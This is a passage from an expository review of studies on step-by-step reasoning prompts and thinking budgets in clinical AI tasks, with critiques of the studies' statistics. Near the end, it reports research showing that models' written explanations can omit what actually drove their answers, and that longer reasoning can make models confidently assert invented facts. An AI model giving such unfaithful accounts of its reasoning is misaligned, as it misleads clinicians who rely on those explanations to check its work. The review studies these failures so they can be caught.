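The model's mistakes in earlier steps also carry over into later ones. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, an early Google model, and found that 46% were correct except for a small error, such as a bad calculation or a missing step. The rest had major errors in understanding or logic.

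If a conclusion depends on k steps, and each is independently right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is p^k. With p = 0.95, that is 77% for five steps and 60% for ten. The odds are better in practice, because some steps don't affect the conclusion and models sometimes correct their own errors. Still, a model that identifies a disease correctly in 80% of cases when it answers immediately might do worse if it has to reason through ten steps first.

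*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) includes an exam question about a 9-year-old boy with leukemia that asks which factor most strongly suggests a poor outcome. The correct answer is a genetic abnormality in the leukemia cells. Given one prompt that asked for reasoning, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote that children generally do better than adults, identified the abnormality and chose correctly. Given another prompt that asked it to think "like a medical expert", it wrote that children under 10 are much more likely to relapse, and chose the boy's age. The reverse is closer to the truth, but the model's answer followed naturally from what it had written.

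### Early results on medical exams

Medical exam questions seemed well suited to chain-of-thought prompting because many describe a patient and require several inferences. Liévin and colleagues tested the method on InstructGPT. Google researchers tested it on Flan-PaLM in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) and on Med-PaLM 2, a medical model, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). All three models answered US medical licensing questions, Indian entrance exam questions (MedMCQA), and yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA).

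| Model | Questions | No reasoning (%) | One chain of reasoning (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | US licensing | 46.0 | 46.1 | 50.0 |
| InstructGPT | MedMCQA | 44.0 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| InstructGPT | PubMedQA | 73.2 | 59.9 | 70.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | US licensing | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | MedMCQA | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | PubMedQA | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |
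| Med-PaLM 2 | US licensing | 79.7 | Not reported | 83.7 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | MedMCQA | 71.3 | Not reported | 71.5 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | PubMedQA | 79.2 | Not reported | 74.0 |

InstructGPT's reasoning scores are averages over five prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and its vote combines the answers from those five prompts and the direct prompt. The Google models' votes combine the answers from 11 chains of reasoning produced with the same prompt. All of the Google models' prompts included solved examples.

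A single chain of reasoning gave no real gain in any of the six comparisons, and it lowered InstructGPT's PubMedQA score by 13 percentage points. PubMedQA questions supply the abstract, so they depend more on reading than on a series of inferences. Longer reasoning may also lead the model to answer "maybe" more often. The loss isn't inevitable, though. After the Google team used separate questions to revise the PubMedQA prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.8% in a single run and 81.8% with voting.

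Voting raised Flan-PaLM's score on licensing questions by 7.3 points, but this doesn't show that reasoning caused the gain, because the vote used 11 answers to each question and the prompt without reasoning used one. A fair test would also take a vote over 11 direct answers, perhaps from differently worded prompts. The same problem affects Med-PaLM 2's score of 85.4% on the licensing questions, which used "ensemble refinement". The model generated 11 answers to each question, then was given those answers and generated 33 revised ones for a final vote.

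Voting provides a useful measure of confidence. Liévin and colleagues had Codex, another OpenAI model, write 100 chains of reasoning for each question. The share of chains that agreed on an answer was a fairly good guide to how likely that answer was to be right. Codex's majority answers scored 60.2% on the licensing questions, just above the pass mark of 60%.

Hother, a doctor and one of the researchers, also reviewed 50 of InstructGPT's chains of reasoning on licensing questions. Of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, 29 contained a reasoning error, 25 showed missing or incorrect knowledge, and 17 contained a misreading. Many had more than one of these problems. This was one person's judgment of an old model, but it suggests why asking for steps did so little. Writing more steps can't supply a missing fact, such as which drug treats a disease, so a guideline passage would help more in those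 cases.

Almost half of the wrong reasoning chains did not reach a single answer. A second prompt, "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is", then made the model pick a letter anyway, so the letter alone did not show the uncertainty.

### Calculation gains more than recall

The exam results fit a broader pattern in which chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct prompts from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it.

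They also ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that includes medicine, up to 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. For the remaining questions, they found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

Some tasks outside mathematics did benefit. Ten models improved significantly on a set of questions written to require several facts, and six improved on stories such as murder mysteries, where the model has to combine clues about motive, means and opportunity. A difficult diagnostic vignette is probably more like a murder mystery than an algebra problem. Chain-of-thought prompting might therefore help when several findings have to be combined, but it is unlikely to help much when a question depends on recalling one fact.

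Even in mathematics, models usually did better when they wrote a small program for ordinary software to run than when they reasoned step by step. Similarly, in the lung cancer experiments, code chose the branch more reliably than a prompt did. A hospital that needs drug doses or risk scores should have the model extract the numbers and let a calculator do the arithmetic.

Asking a model to reason step by step probably helps less now than it did in 2022. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default on reasoning problems. For such models, a plain question and a chain-of-thought prompt can produce nearly the same output, while a direct prompt has to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. A large gap between direct and chain-of-thought prompts may therefore show only that telling the model to answer with one letter made its answers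 worse.

### A test on 300 mouth lesions

Diagnostic cases are closer to clinical work than exam questions are, particularly when a biopsy establishes the right answer. For *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected photographs and short histories of 300 mouth lesions from three Egyptian university clinics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialists each listed three possible diagnoses per lesion, with probabilities.

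The direct prompt asked only for the list. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason silently step by step, then give the list. A "self-reflection" prompt asked for a provisional diagnosis, a short critique of it, and a final decision to keep or revise it.

| | Top diagnosis correct (%) | Correct diagnosis among the three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 61 | 76 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 55 | 82 |
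| Direct prompt | 49 | 70 |
| Self-reflection prompt | 49 | 73 |

Hassanein and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy in an overall test of the three prompts and the specialists (p = 0.41), or in any comparison between two of the prompts. They still call prompting strategy "a core determinant of both diagnostic accuracy and narrative quality".

That doesn't prove the prompts were equally good, because the statistics seem to come from far fewer than 300 cases. According to the paper, the direct and chain-of-thought prompts disagreed on only six cases, with a net gain of two for chain-of-thought. Two cases equal the reported difference of 6 percentage points only if the total is about 33. The 95% interval, from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 24, is also too wide for 300 paired cases, where the margin would be at most about 11 points either way even if the prompts disagreed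 on every case.

In the paper's breakdown by difficulty, however, the chain-of-thought prompt produced 165 correct top diagnoses and the direct prompt produced 144. If those counts are right and exactly one prompt was correct in 30% of cases, McNemar's statistic would be 21²/90 = 4.9, which would make the gain statistically significant. The published numbers are not enough to determine whether the chain-of-thought prompt improved accuracy.

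If stepwise reasoning did help, it helped only with the easy lesions, where correct diagnoses rose from 36 to 57 out of 84. The specialists got 75 of the 84 right. The two prompts had identical scores on medium and hard lesions, which doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that stepwise reasoning helps with complex cases.

The claim about quality has better support. Two pathologists, who didn't know which prompt had produced each list, scored the chain-of-thought lists 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale. But the experiment provides little evidence about written reasoning, because the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason silently. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so it was probably reasoning under the direct prompt too.

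*AI in the Hot Seat* (Cicek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models from 2024 the same chain-of-thought prompt for 12 heart emergencies. GPT-4o scored 87.4 out of 120, compared with 80.7 for early-career cardiologists, who were not told to reason step by step. The study can't show whether asking for steps improved GPT-4o's score, because it didn't also test the models with a direct prompt.

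### Prompts that ask the model to monitor its own reasoning

Some prompts ask the model to look for flaws in its thinking. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) compared six prompting strategies on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "meta-cognitive" prompt asked the model what biases might influence its judgment and what was uncertain about the case. Answers to this prompt averaged 73.2 out of 110, versus 64.8 for the baseline prompt.

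Six clinicians graded the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them, which is a strength of the design. But each prompt produced only 15 answers, one from each model on each of five cases. Esmaeilzadeh's own calculation called for at least 64 per prompt. The standard deviations were 12.1 and 15.3, so an ordinary t-test gives:

(73.2 − 64.8) / √(12.1²/15 + 15.3²/15) ≈ 1.7

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.1, whereas the paper reports one below 0.001. Treating the six clinicians' grades as separate observations would produce a much smaller p-value, but the six grades of each answer amount to only one test of the prompt. A paired analysis might legitimately find stronger evidence, because it would remove the variation in difficulty between cases, which ranged from a simple urinary infection to a family dispute over a feeding tube.

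The meta-cognitive prompt's reported total of 73.2 also doesn't match its scores for the five parts of the grading scale, which add up to 76.2. The baseline's scores add up correctly.

The baseline template also asked the model to analyze the case "step-by-step", so the study compares self-monitoring with a more ordinary request for reasoning, not with a direct prompt. The grading favored self-monitoring to some extent, because 25 of the 110 points were for ethics and transparency, and an answer that listed its uncertainties could score higher with the same diagnosis. The score for diagnostic accuracy alone rose from 16.3 to 18.7 out of 25, which is encouraging but uncertain with 15 answers.

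In the test on mouth lesions, the self-reflection prompt had the same top-diagnosis accuracy as the direct prompt. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that self-monitoring improves diagnosis. Self-monitoring may still make an answer easier to review, since Esmaeilzadeh counted an average of 4.2 explicit reasoning steps with the meta-cognitive prompt and 1.8 with the baseline.

### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

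Reasoning models work through a problem whether or not the prompt asks them to, so adding "think step by step" helps them less. The results for GPT-OSS-120B on psychiatric notes and o1-preview on medical tests are consistent with this.

The more important choice with these models is how long they reason. Some let the user set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model can use to reason before it answers. Others offer levels of effort, such as low, medium and high.

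Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tested thinking budgets, which limit how many tokens a model can use to reason, on 15 sets of 200 medical multiple-choice questions. The budgets were 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, plus no limit. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 70 billion.

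Accuracy rose quickly up to 256 tokens and more slowly after 512. Thinking improved the smaller models by 15% to 20% and the larger ones by 5% to 10%. The models benefited from longer reasoning on neurology questions than on cardiology questions, which they often answered correctly without any.

Bi and colleagues summarize the results with a formula:

accuracy = 0.08 × ln(thinking tokens + 1) + terms for model size and difficulty

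The formula is a poor guide to choosing a budget. It predicts that going from 0 to 256 tokens adds 0.08 × ln(257) = 0.44, or 44 percentage points, far more than the researchers report. It also predicts about 5.5 extra points each time the budget doubles, without limit, but the researchers found only small gains beyond 512 tokens.

The low-budget results also need some caution. DeepSeek-R1 has no budget setting, so the researchers let it finish reasoning and then cut the text off at the chosen length. A low score at 128 tokens may therefore reflect interrupted reasoning, and a model that kept its reasoning short from the start might do better.

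One of their cases shows both the appeal and the risk of long reasoning. A 39-year-old woman had diabetes and an abnormal blood protein, either of which can damage nerves. She had had nerve damage for eight months, but doctors had found her high blood sugar only in the last two, so the question's correct answer is the protein. With no limit on reasoning length, Qwen3-235B alternated between the two explanations for more than 2,000 words before it used the dates to choose correctly.

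However, the same model had also chosen correctly with no thinking and with budgets of 64 and 128 tokens. At 256 tokens its recorded response was a list of four possible causes, including diabetes, and at 512 a list of three. It did not return to the single correct answer until 1,024 tokens. Several smaller Qwen3 models did need the long reasoning to reach that answer. A team that tested only a short budget and an unlimited one would have missed the bad results in between.

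### When more thinking adds wrong answers

Longer reasoning is least useful when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three sets of non-medical fact questions. The models had no web search.

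More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy for most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but didn't improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved as its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the lowest limits stopped it before it had finished.

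The researchers explain this with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as a particular person's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. Reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so for such a fact:

information in the answer about the fact ≤ information in the model about the fact

Extra reasoning can help a model use what it knows, but it can't replace missing knowledge. It probably won't help a model that doesn't know the exact dose limit of a rare drug. It can often help with a diagnosis, because the findings in the case narrow down the possibilities.

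Longer reasoning also made some models less likely to say "I don't know", even though most of the prompts told them to do so unless they were sure of the answer. On one set of questions, it raised the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, by 25 percentage points. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions the model had previously declined. In one example, the model began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

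The effect wasn't universal. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Zhao and colleagues also point out that turning thinking on can still be better than leaving it off, even when extending it adds little benefit.

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy in mathematics, where written steps help most. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced models to use a minimum number of thinking tokens on three sets of math problems, and accuracy fell at the larger budgets. This is mainly evidence against adding "keep thinking" to a prompt, because forcing a model to continue after it has reached an answer is different from letting it decide how long to think. All of these budget tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the best setting for a newer model could be quite different.

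### Choosing a prompt for a vignette task

For an ordinary model, it makes sense to test three prompts: the plain question, the question with a request for only the answer, and the question with a request for steps before the answer. The plain question shows whether the model reasons by default. For a reasoning model, it is better to test the plain question at two or three levels of reasoning effort. Every test needs an output limit high enough for the model to finish its response.

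The decision to ask for step-by-step reasoning should depend on how many diagnoses it corrects and how many it spoils. Suppose that, on 400 vignettes, asking for steps corrects 30 wrong diagnoses and spoils 24 right ones. The net gain is 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. That isn't good evidence of a benefit, and the longer answers cost more and take longer. The direct prompt would be the sensible default, unless clinicians want to read the reasoning. If the steps corrected 50 diagnoses and spoiled 15, the gain would be 8.75 points, well above the margin of error. The team should still read the 15 spoiled cases, since a few dangerous errors could outweigh many minor corrections.

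Reading the spoiled cases is also the best way to find out whether reasoning is causing the harm. The warning signs are fairly specific:

- The model names the right diagnosis early and then abandons it without any new evidence from the case.
- It states a false medical fact or misreads a test result, and the conclusion depends on it.
- A guess becomes more confident as the text goes on, although the model has added only unsupported details.
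- It answers questions that it correctly declined to answer with less reasoning.
- It discusses several diagnoses without choosing one, and the required format makes it pick one anyway.

The remedy depends on the problem. If the model states a false fact, the prompt should include a guideline passage or another reliable source. If it miscalculates, it should have access to a calculator. If it keeps abandoning correct diagnoses, a lower effort setting or a direct prompt is worth testing on new cases. If it expresses certainty that the case doesn't support, the answer format should let it reply that the case doesn't contain enough information, and the scoring should give credit for that reply when it is correct.

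## Asking for step-by-step reasoning on clinical notes

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on exam questions outside calculation, but it has more often lowered scores on clinical notes. In the largest test, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (September 2025), Wu and colleagues gave 95 models a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt for each of the 87 BRIDGE tasks, which span nine languages. Of these, 68 use hospital notes or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include predicting whether a patient will die, listing the drugs in a note, and assigning diagnosis codes to a Spanish case report.

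The direct prompt included the line "Return your answer in the following format. DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to work step by step and "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". Programs scored only the final answer, and a model's overall score was the average of its accuracy, F1 and ROUGE scores across all tasks.

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Change |
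|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (largest gain) | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.1 |
| BioMistral-7B (largest loss) | 20.4 | 10.8 | −9.6 |

According to the paper, 82 of the 95 models scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting, and ten of the 13 that improved gained less than one point. That count is slightly off, as the appendix table lists 97 models, of which 83 scored lower, 13 higher and one the same. By either count, about 86% of the models did worse, and the average loss was about 2.3 points.

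Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 points either way, so GPT-4o's loss is clear, but many of the gains could be noise. The 95 tests are not independent, because every model had the same notes, pair of prompts and marking programs. A flaw in any of these could lower most of the scores at once.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that stronger models cope better with chain-of-thought prompting, but their results give little reason to think that the loss shrinks as models improve. They sorted the models into five groups by their direct scores, and the average relative loss rose from 5.8% in the strongest group to 9.9% in the weakest. The weakest group's relative loss is larger only because it is divided by a lower direct score. In points, the strongest group lost more on average, about 2.4 compared with 1.9.

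### Looking for the cause in the written reasoning

The researchers ran four further analyses to find out what went wrong. In the first, for each of four models, they sorted the cases in every task by the number of words of reasoning and divided them into ten equal groups. With GPT-4o, the relative loss from chain-of-thought prompting grew from about 5% in the group with the shortest reasoning to about 15% in the group with the longest. With Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

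Scoring both prompts on the same cases removes only some of the effect of case difficulty. A model may write more when it is unsure, and its answer can also change more easily in those cases. Relative losses also exaggerate the trend if scores are lower on hard cases, since a constant loss of 3 points is 5% of a score of 60 but 10% of a score of 30. To show that longer reasoning itself lowers scores, an experiment would have to vary its length on the same cases, for example by asking for two sentences or ten.

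The second analysis measured how closely the reasoning kept to the note. A program called cTAKES listed the medical concepts in each text, treating different names for the same thing as one concept. Wu and colleagues then calculated two measures:

overlap = concepts in both texts / concepts in either text

coverage = concepts in both texts / concepts in the note

Suppose a note mentions chest pain, diabetes, metformin and raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), and the reasoning mentions chest pain, raised troponin and a heart attack. The two texts share two of five distinct concepts, so overlap is 2/5 = 0.40. The reasoning includes two of the note's four concepts, so coverage is 2/4 = 0.50.

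When overlap or coverage was higher, scores were higher and chain-of-thought prompting reduced them less, as we'd expect if reasoning fails by departing from the details of the patient's case. However, the measures are crude. In the example, leaving out "heart attack" would raise the overlap to 0.50, even though it may well be the right diagnosis, and copying the whole note would give a perfect score. The measures also match concepts rather than facts, so "no chest pain" counts as a match for "chest pain." And high coverage may just reflect an easy case, such as a short note that states the answer.

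For the third analysis, the researchers compared the words in reasoning that led to right and wrong answers. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) and "pft" (a lung function test) were more common when the answer was wrong, and names of diseases and treatments when it was right. The researchers had removed any word that also appeared in the note, so the remaining numbers were ones the model had calculated, converted or made up, which makes them worth checking. But this analysis didn't compare the two prompts, and notes full of test results may be hard under any prompt.

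OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, checked the reasoning of four models for three kinds of error. The models had to predict death and diagnose disease from hospital records.

| Share of answers with this error (%) | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or false claim | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Important fact left out | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning incomplete | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

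Wu and colleagues name invented and omitted facts as the main failures. Me-LLaMA made nearly all the omissions, probably because its training focused on medical questions and not on patient records. The other three models rarely omitted facts, and their main problem was invention. A clinical expert who checked a sample of 200 also found past illnesses treated as current.

The expert agreed with at least 97% of the errors the judge flagged, so few were false alarms, but this doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. It's also unclear how much these errors lowered the scores. A direct answer has no written reasoning, so there is nothing to compare the error rates with.

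### Other possible reasons for the lower scores

Some of the loss may come from answers that the marking programs couldn't read. In the BRIDGE paper by Wu and colleagues, the programs replaced an unreadable answer with a random label if the task had fixed labels, and otherwise treated it as empty. If chain-of-thought prompting made 5% of previously readable extraction answers unreadable, the extraction score would fall by roughly 5%, even if the model understood the notes just as well. For comparison, GPT-4o's overall relative loss was 8%. Unreadable answers were common enough that the analysis of concepts included only models with more than 90% readable answers under the chain-of-thought prompt.

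ROUGE could account for part of the drop in scores on written answers, because it counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. After a long analysis, a model may give a terse conclusion, which can score low even if the advice is right.

The direct prompt also still let reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason, since it banned explanations only in the answer. For these models, the written analysis requested by the chain-of-thought prompt was in addition to that reasoning.

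BRIDGE includes a more informative comparison, because eight of its Qwen3 models can run with their built-in reasoning on or off. The table gives their overall scores.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off, direct prompt | Reasoning off, chain-of-thought prompt | Reasoning on, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15.2 | 16.6 | 20.4 |
| 1.7B | 22.0 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
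| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

Turning on the built-in reasoning raised every score, by 1.7 to 6.1 points, while asking for steps in the prompt raised three scores and lowered five. So reasoning about clinical notes isn't harmful in itself. Built-in reasoning may work better because the developers trained the models to do it, or because it stays separate from the answer and so doesn't disturb its format. These are all 2025 models from one family, but the result suggests trying a model's own reasoning setting before adding "think step by step" to the prompt.

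This may also explain why findings on output length appear to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that among models of at least 30 billion parameters released in 2025, those with longer outputs tended to score higher on English classification tasks. But this compares different models, and those with the longest outputs are often newer reasoning models. Within a single model, the longest reasoning was still associated with the largest performance losses.

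### Four more wordings of each prompt

The results from a single pair of prompts could depend on how they were worded, so Wu and colleagues wrote four more versions of each prompt and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, Qwen2.5-72B and Athene-V2, a variant of Qwen. In one version they asked the model to reason "like a clinical expert", and in another they asked it to break the task into steps as a clinician would.

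Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score in all 20 combinations of model and wording, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The average loss across the four models was 2.9 points with the original pair and 2.4 with the new pairs. The effect therefore wasn't caused by the original wording, though that wording may have made it look slightly larger.

The new wordings don't rule out the other explanations. Every direct version still banned explanation, every chain-of-thought version still asked for free-form reasoning before the answer, and the answer formats and marking programs stayed the same. None of the four models was a reasoning model. The check also didn't include a plain question that neither asks for reasoning nor forbids it, which is what many clinicians would type.

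### Where asking for steps helped

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, July 2025). Models were given a passage from a clinical trial report and had to decide whether it supported or contradicted a statement. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.643 with a direct prompt and 0.800 with a chain-of-thought prompt.

In one example, the statement is that a trial excludes patients with vitamin D deficiency, but according to the passage, patients must have a serum 25OHD level below 40 ng/ml. To answer, the model has to recognize 25OHD as a measure of vitamin D, see that a low level means deficiency, and notice that the trial requires deficiency rather than excluding it. Writing out the steps could plausibly help with this. GPT-4o-mini's gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across all six kinds of inference that the researchers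 labeled, from comparing numbers to recognizing synonyms.

Four smaller models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, gained less. Phi-4-mini-reasoning rose from 0.589 to 0.680, while a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 0.560 to 0.562.

Jullien and colleagues call prompt structure "a primary driver" of clinical reasoning performance because the choice among five prompts explained 44% of the variance in F1 that remained after accounting for differences between models and the effect of extra training. This figure doesn't measure how much a good prompt raises the score.

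Extra training probably inflated that figure. The researchers trained each small model on 500 solved examples written in the style of the prompt it would later receive. This training raised scores by 8 to 12 points with the reasoning prompts but lowered them by about 2 with the direct prompt, which widened the gap between prompts. GPT-4o-mini did not receive this training, so its gain is better evidence of the effect of prompting alone.

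Trial reports are also tidier than hospital notes, and each passage contained what the model needed. The researchers tested sentences from real notes too, from a collection called MedNLI, but there they compared the reasoning prompts only with one another, not with a direct prompt.

Still, asking for steps can help with real notes. In Verhees and colleagues' test on psychiatric admission notes, it gave Llama-3.1-70B its highest accuracy for seven of 12 symptoms. The same model lost an average of 4.0 points across BRIDGE's 87 tasks, though it may still have gained on some of them. Both positive results come from tasks where the model makes one yes-or-no judgment about a text. Many BRIDGE tasks instead require it to list every relevant item, with the right attributes, in a set format.

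Solved examples helped much more consistently on BRIDGE. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen examples to the prompt, 91 of 95 models improved, and GPT-4o rose from 44.2 to 52.6. The gains were especially large for extraction. This suggests that models often didn't know the labelers' conventions, such as which words count as part of a symptom, and couldn't work them out by reasoning. Even with examples, models scored only around 15% on assigning medical codes, probably because they don't know the codes well enough.

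### A newer test on patient records

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 301 questions clinicians wrote about real patient records from Stanford. Some questions required a single fact, such as a list of allergies, and others required combining information from several parts of the record. GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers against answers written by clinicians.

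| Setup | Correct (%) | Invented facts (%) | Failed to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 24.6 | 9.6 | 58.8 |
| Prompt with four set reasoning steps | 19.3 | 0.3 | 76.1 |

With its built-in extended thinking, the model scored 26.6%, which was not significantly better than with the direct prompt. However, this is a weak test of long reasoning, since the model used on average only about 70 to 136 of the 3,000 thinking tokens allowed, perhaps because the prompt asked for a concise answer.

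The four-step prompt almost eliminated invented facts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that invention was the main fault in written reasoning, because they looked for invented claims anywhere in the reasoning, while Basu gave each response a single label. Claude also avoided many inventions by not answering. Basu considers this worthwhile, since a missing answer prompts a clinician to look further and a confident false one may not. That's reasonable for high-risk questions, but a system that fails to answer three quarters of the time isn't much use.

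The low scores partly reflect the study's design. Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, which may have removed some answers, and counted a refusal as a failure even if the text was insufficient. The drop from 24.6% to 19.3% is about 16 questions and could be partly chance. An earlier run on 22 questions had favored reasoning, with seven correct answers with it and five without, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

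Among questions that needed the same number of steps, Claude used more thinking tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. Basu interprets this as the model using more tokens on questions that are harder for it. This could plausibly also explain why longer reasoning went with worse performance in the BRIDGE analysis.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested language models on 1,664 questions about the records of breast cancer patients. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.4%, while an ordinary model with 4 billion scored 91.1%. But larger reasoning models from the same family as the first scored 92.7% and 94.8%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

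### Does the reasoning show where the answer came from?

Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which written reasoning lets a clinician check an answer, but asking for it may make the answer less accurate. Whether asking for reasoning is worthwhile depends on how many more errors it helps the clinician catch. Suppose a direct prompt gives 80 right answers out of 100 and a chain-of-thought prompt gives 77. Clinicians who read the reasoning would have to catch at least three more wrong answers than they would without it to make up the difference. If persuasive reasoning also led them to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have caught, they'd have to catch even more of the others.

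Reading a model's reasoning is most useful if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, but it may not be. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of unfinished reasoning in clinical models, cites experiments by Turpin, Chen and their colleagues in which models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. If every solved example in a prompt ended with "will be readmitted", a model might copy that pattern and then attribute its prediction to the patient's heart failure. The explanation would look sensible, and a clinician would have no way to see the real cause.

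*MamaReason* describes a test of faithfulness in which Lanham and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and had them answer from the incomplete text. If the answers are nearly always the same as with the full reasoning, the later steps probably had little effect on them. If the answers change, the text did affect them, though this doesn't prove that each stated reason did.

A hospital can also edit the note to test the reasoning. If a potassium level of 6.1 is decisive in the written reasoning, changing it to 4.1 should change the recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, the potassium level probably wasn't decisive.

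### Quoting the note or explaining afterward

To check a model's answer, a clinician may need only a quotation of the sentence that supports it, rather than a full chain of reasoning. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the note, which makes invented text easy to catch, and a clinician can read it in a few seconds. The quotation may still be irrelevant, out of date or contradicted elsewhere in the record.

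Several recent systems link reasoning to evidence in this way, although tests so far don't show that it makes answers more accurate. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) used GPT-5 to write artificial neurology clinic letters, along with reasoning that picked out the phrases about seizures, interpreted the dates and calculated seizure frequency. The researchers then trained smaller models on the letters and reasoning. They argue that clinicians can use such reasoning to judge whether a letter supports the answer, which is plausible for a calculation that depends on two or three phrases.

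*EHR-R1* (2025) divides each answer into extracted facts, reasoning and a final result. Clinicians rated whether the facts and reasoning supported the result, but the researchers hid the full record from them and told them to assume the result was correct. The ratings can therefore show whether an argument is coherent, but not whether the model invented a fact or overlooked one that pointed to a different diagnosis.

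*GLoC-EHR* (2026) used an automatic matcher to check how well models' cited evidence was supported. The small Qwen3 model at the core of the system had a support precision of 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the full system scored slightly lower. The matcher may have been too strict, but readers can't assume that a citation supports the claim beside it.

Another option is to ask for the answer first and the explanation second. The explanation can't change an answer the model has already written, so accuracy should stay close to that of a direct prompt. But the model then has to justify its answer even if it's wrong, and readers can learn little from the explanation about how the model reached that answer.

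None of these studies compared such prompts with a direct prompt on the same notes, but a hospital could do this by testing four prompts that ask for different outputs: the answer alone, free-form reasoning and then the answer, a supporting quotation and then the answer, or the answer followed by a quotation and a short explanation. The third prompt would also test the idea about grounding. If chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy because the reasoning departs from the note, quoting the note first should recover some of the lost accuracy.

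## How accuracy changes with the length of the patient record

The tests of step-by-step reasoning kept the clinical text the same and changed the instruction. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to change the text, and a long record usually differs from a short one in more than its number of tokens. Take the invented metformin patient, whose latest eGFR was 38. If 30 pages of records replace the short case, a model could go wrong for several reasons:

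- The record may be longer than the context window, so the software cuts off the page with the latest eGFR.
- The record may fit, but most of it is about knee pain and flu shots, and something irrelevant influences the answer.
- The important facts may be far apart, or in a part of the text that the model tends to overlook.
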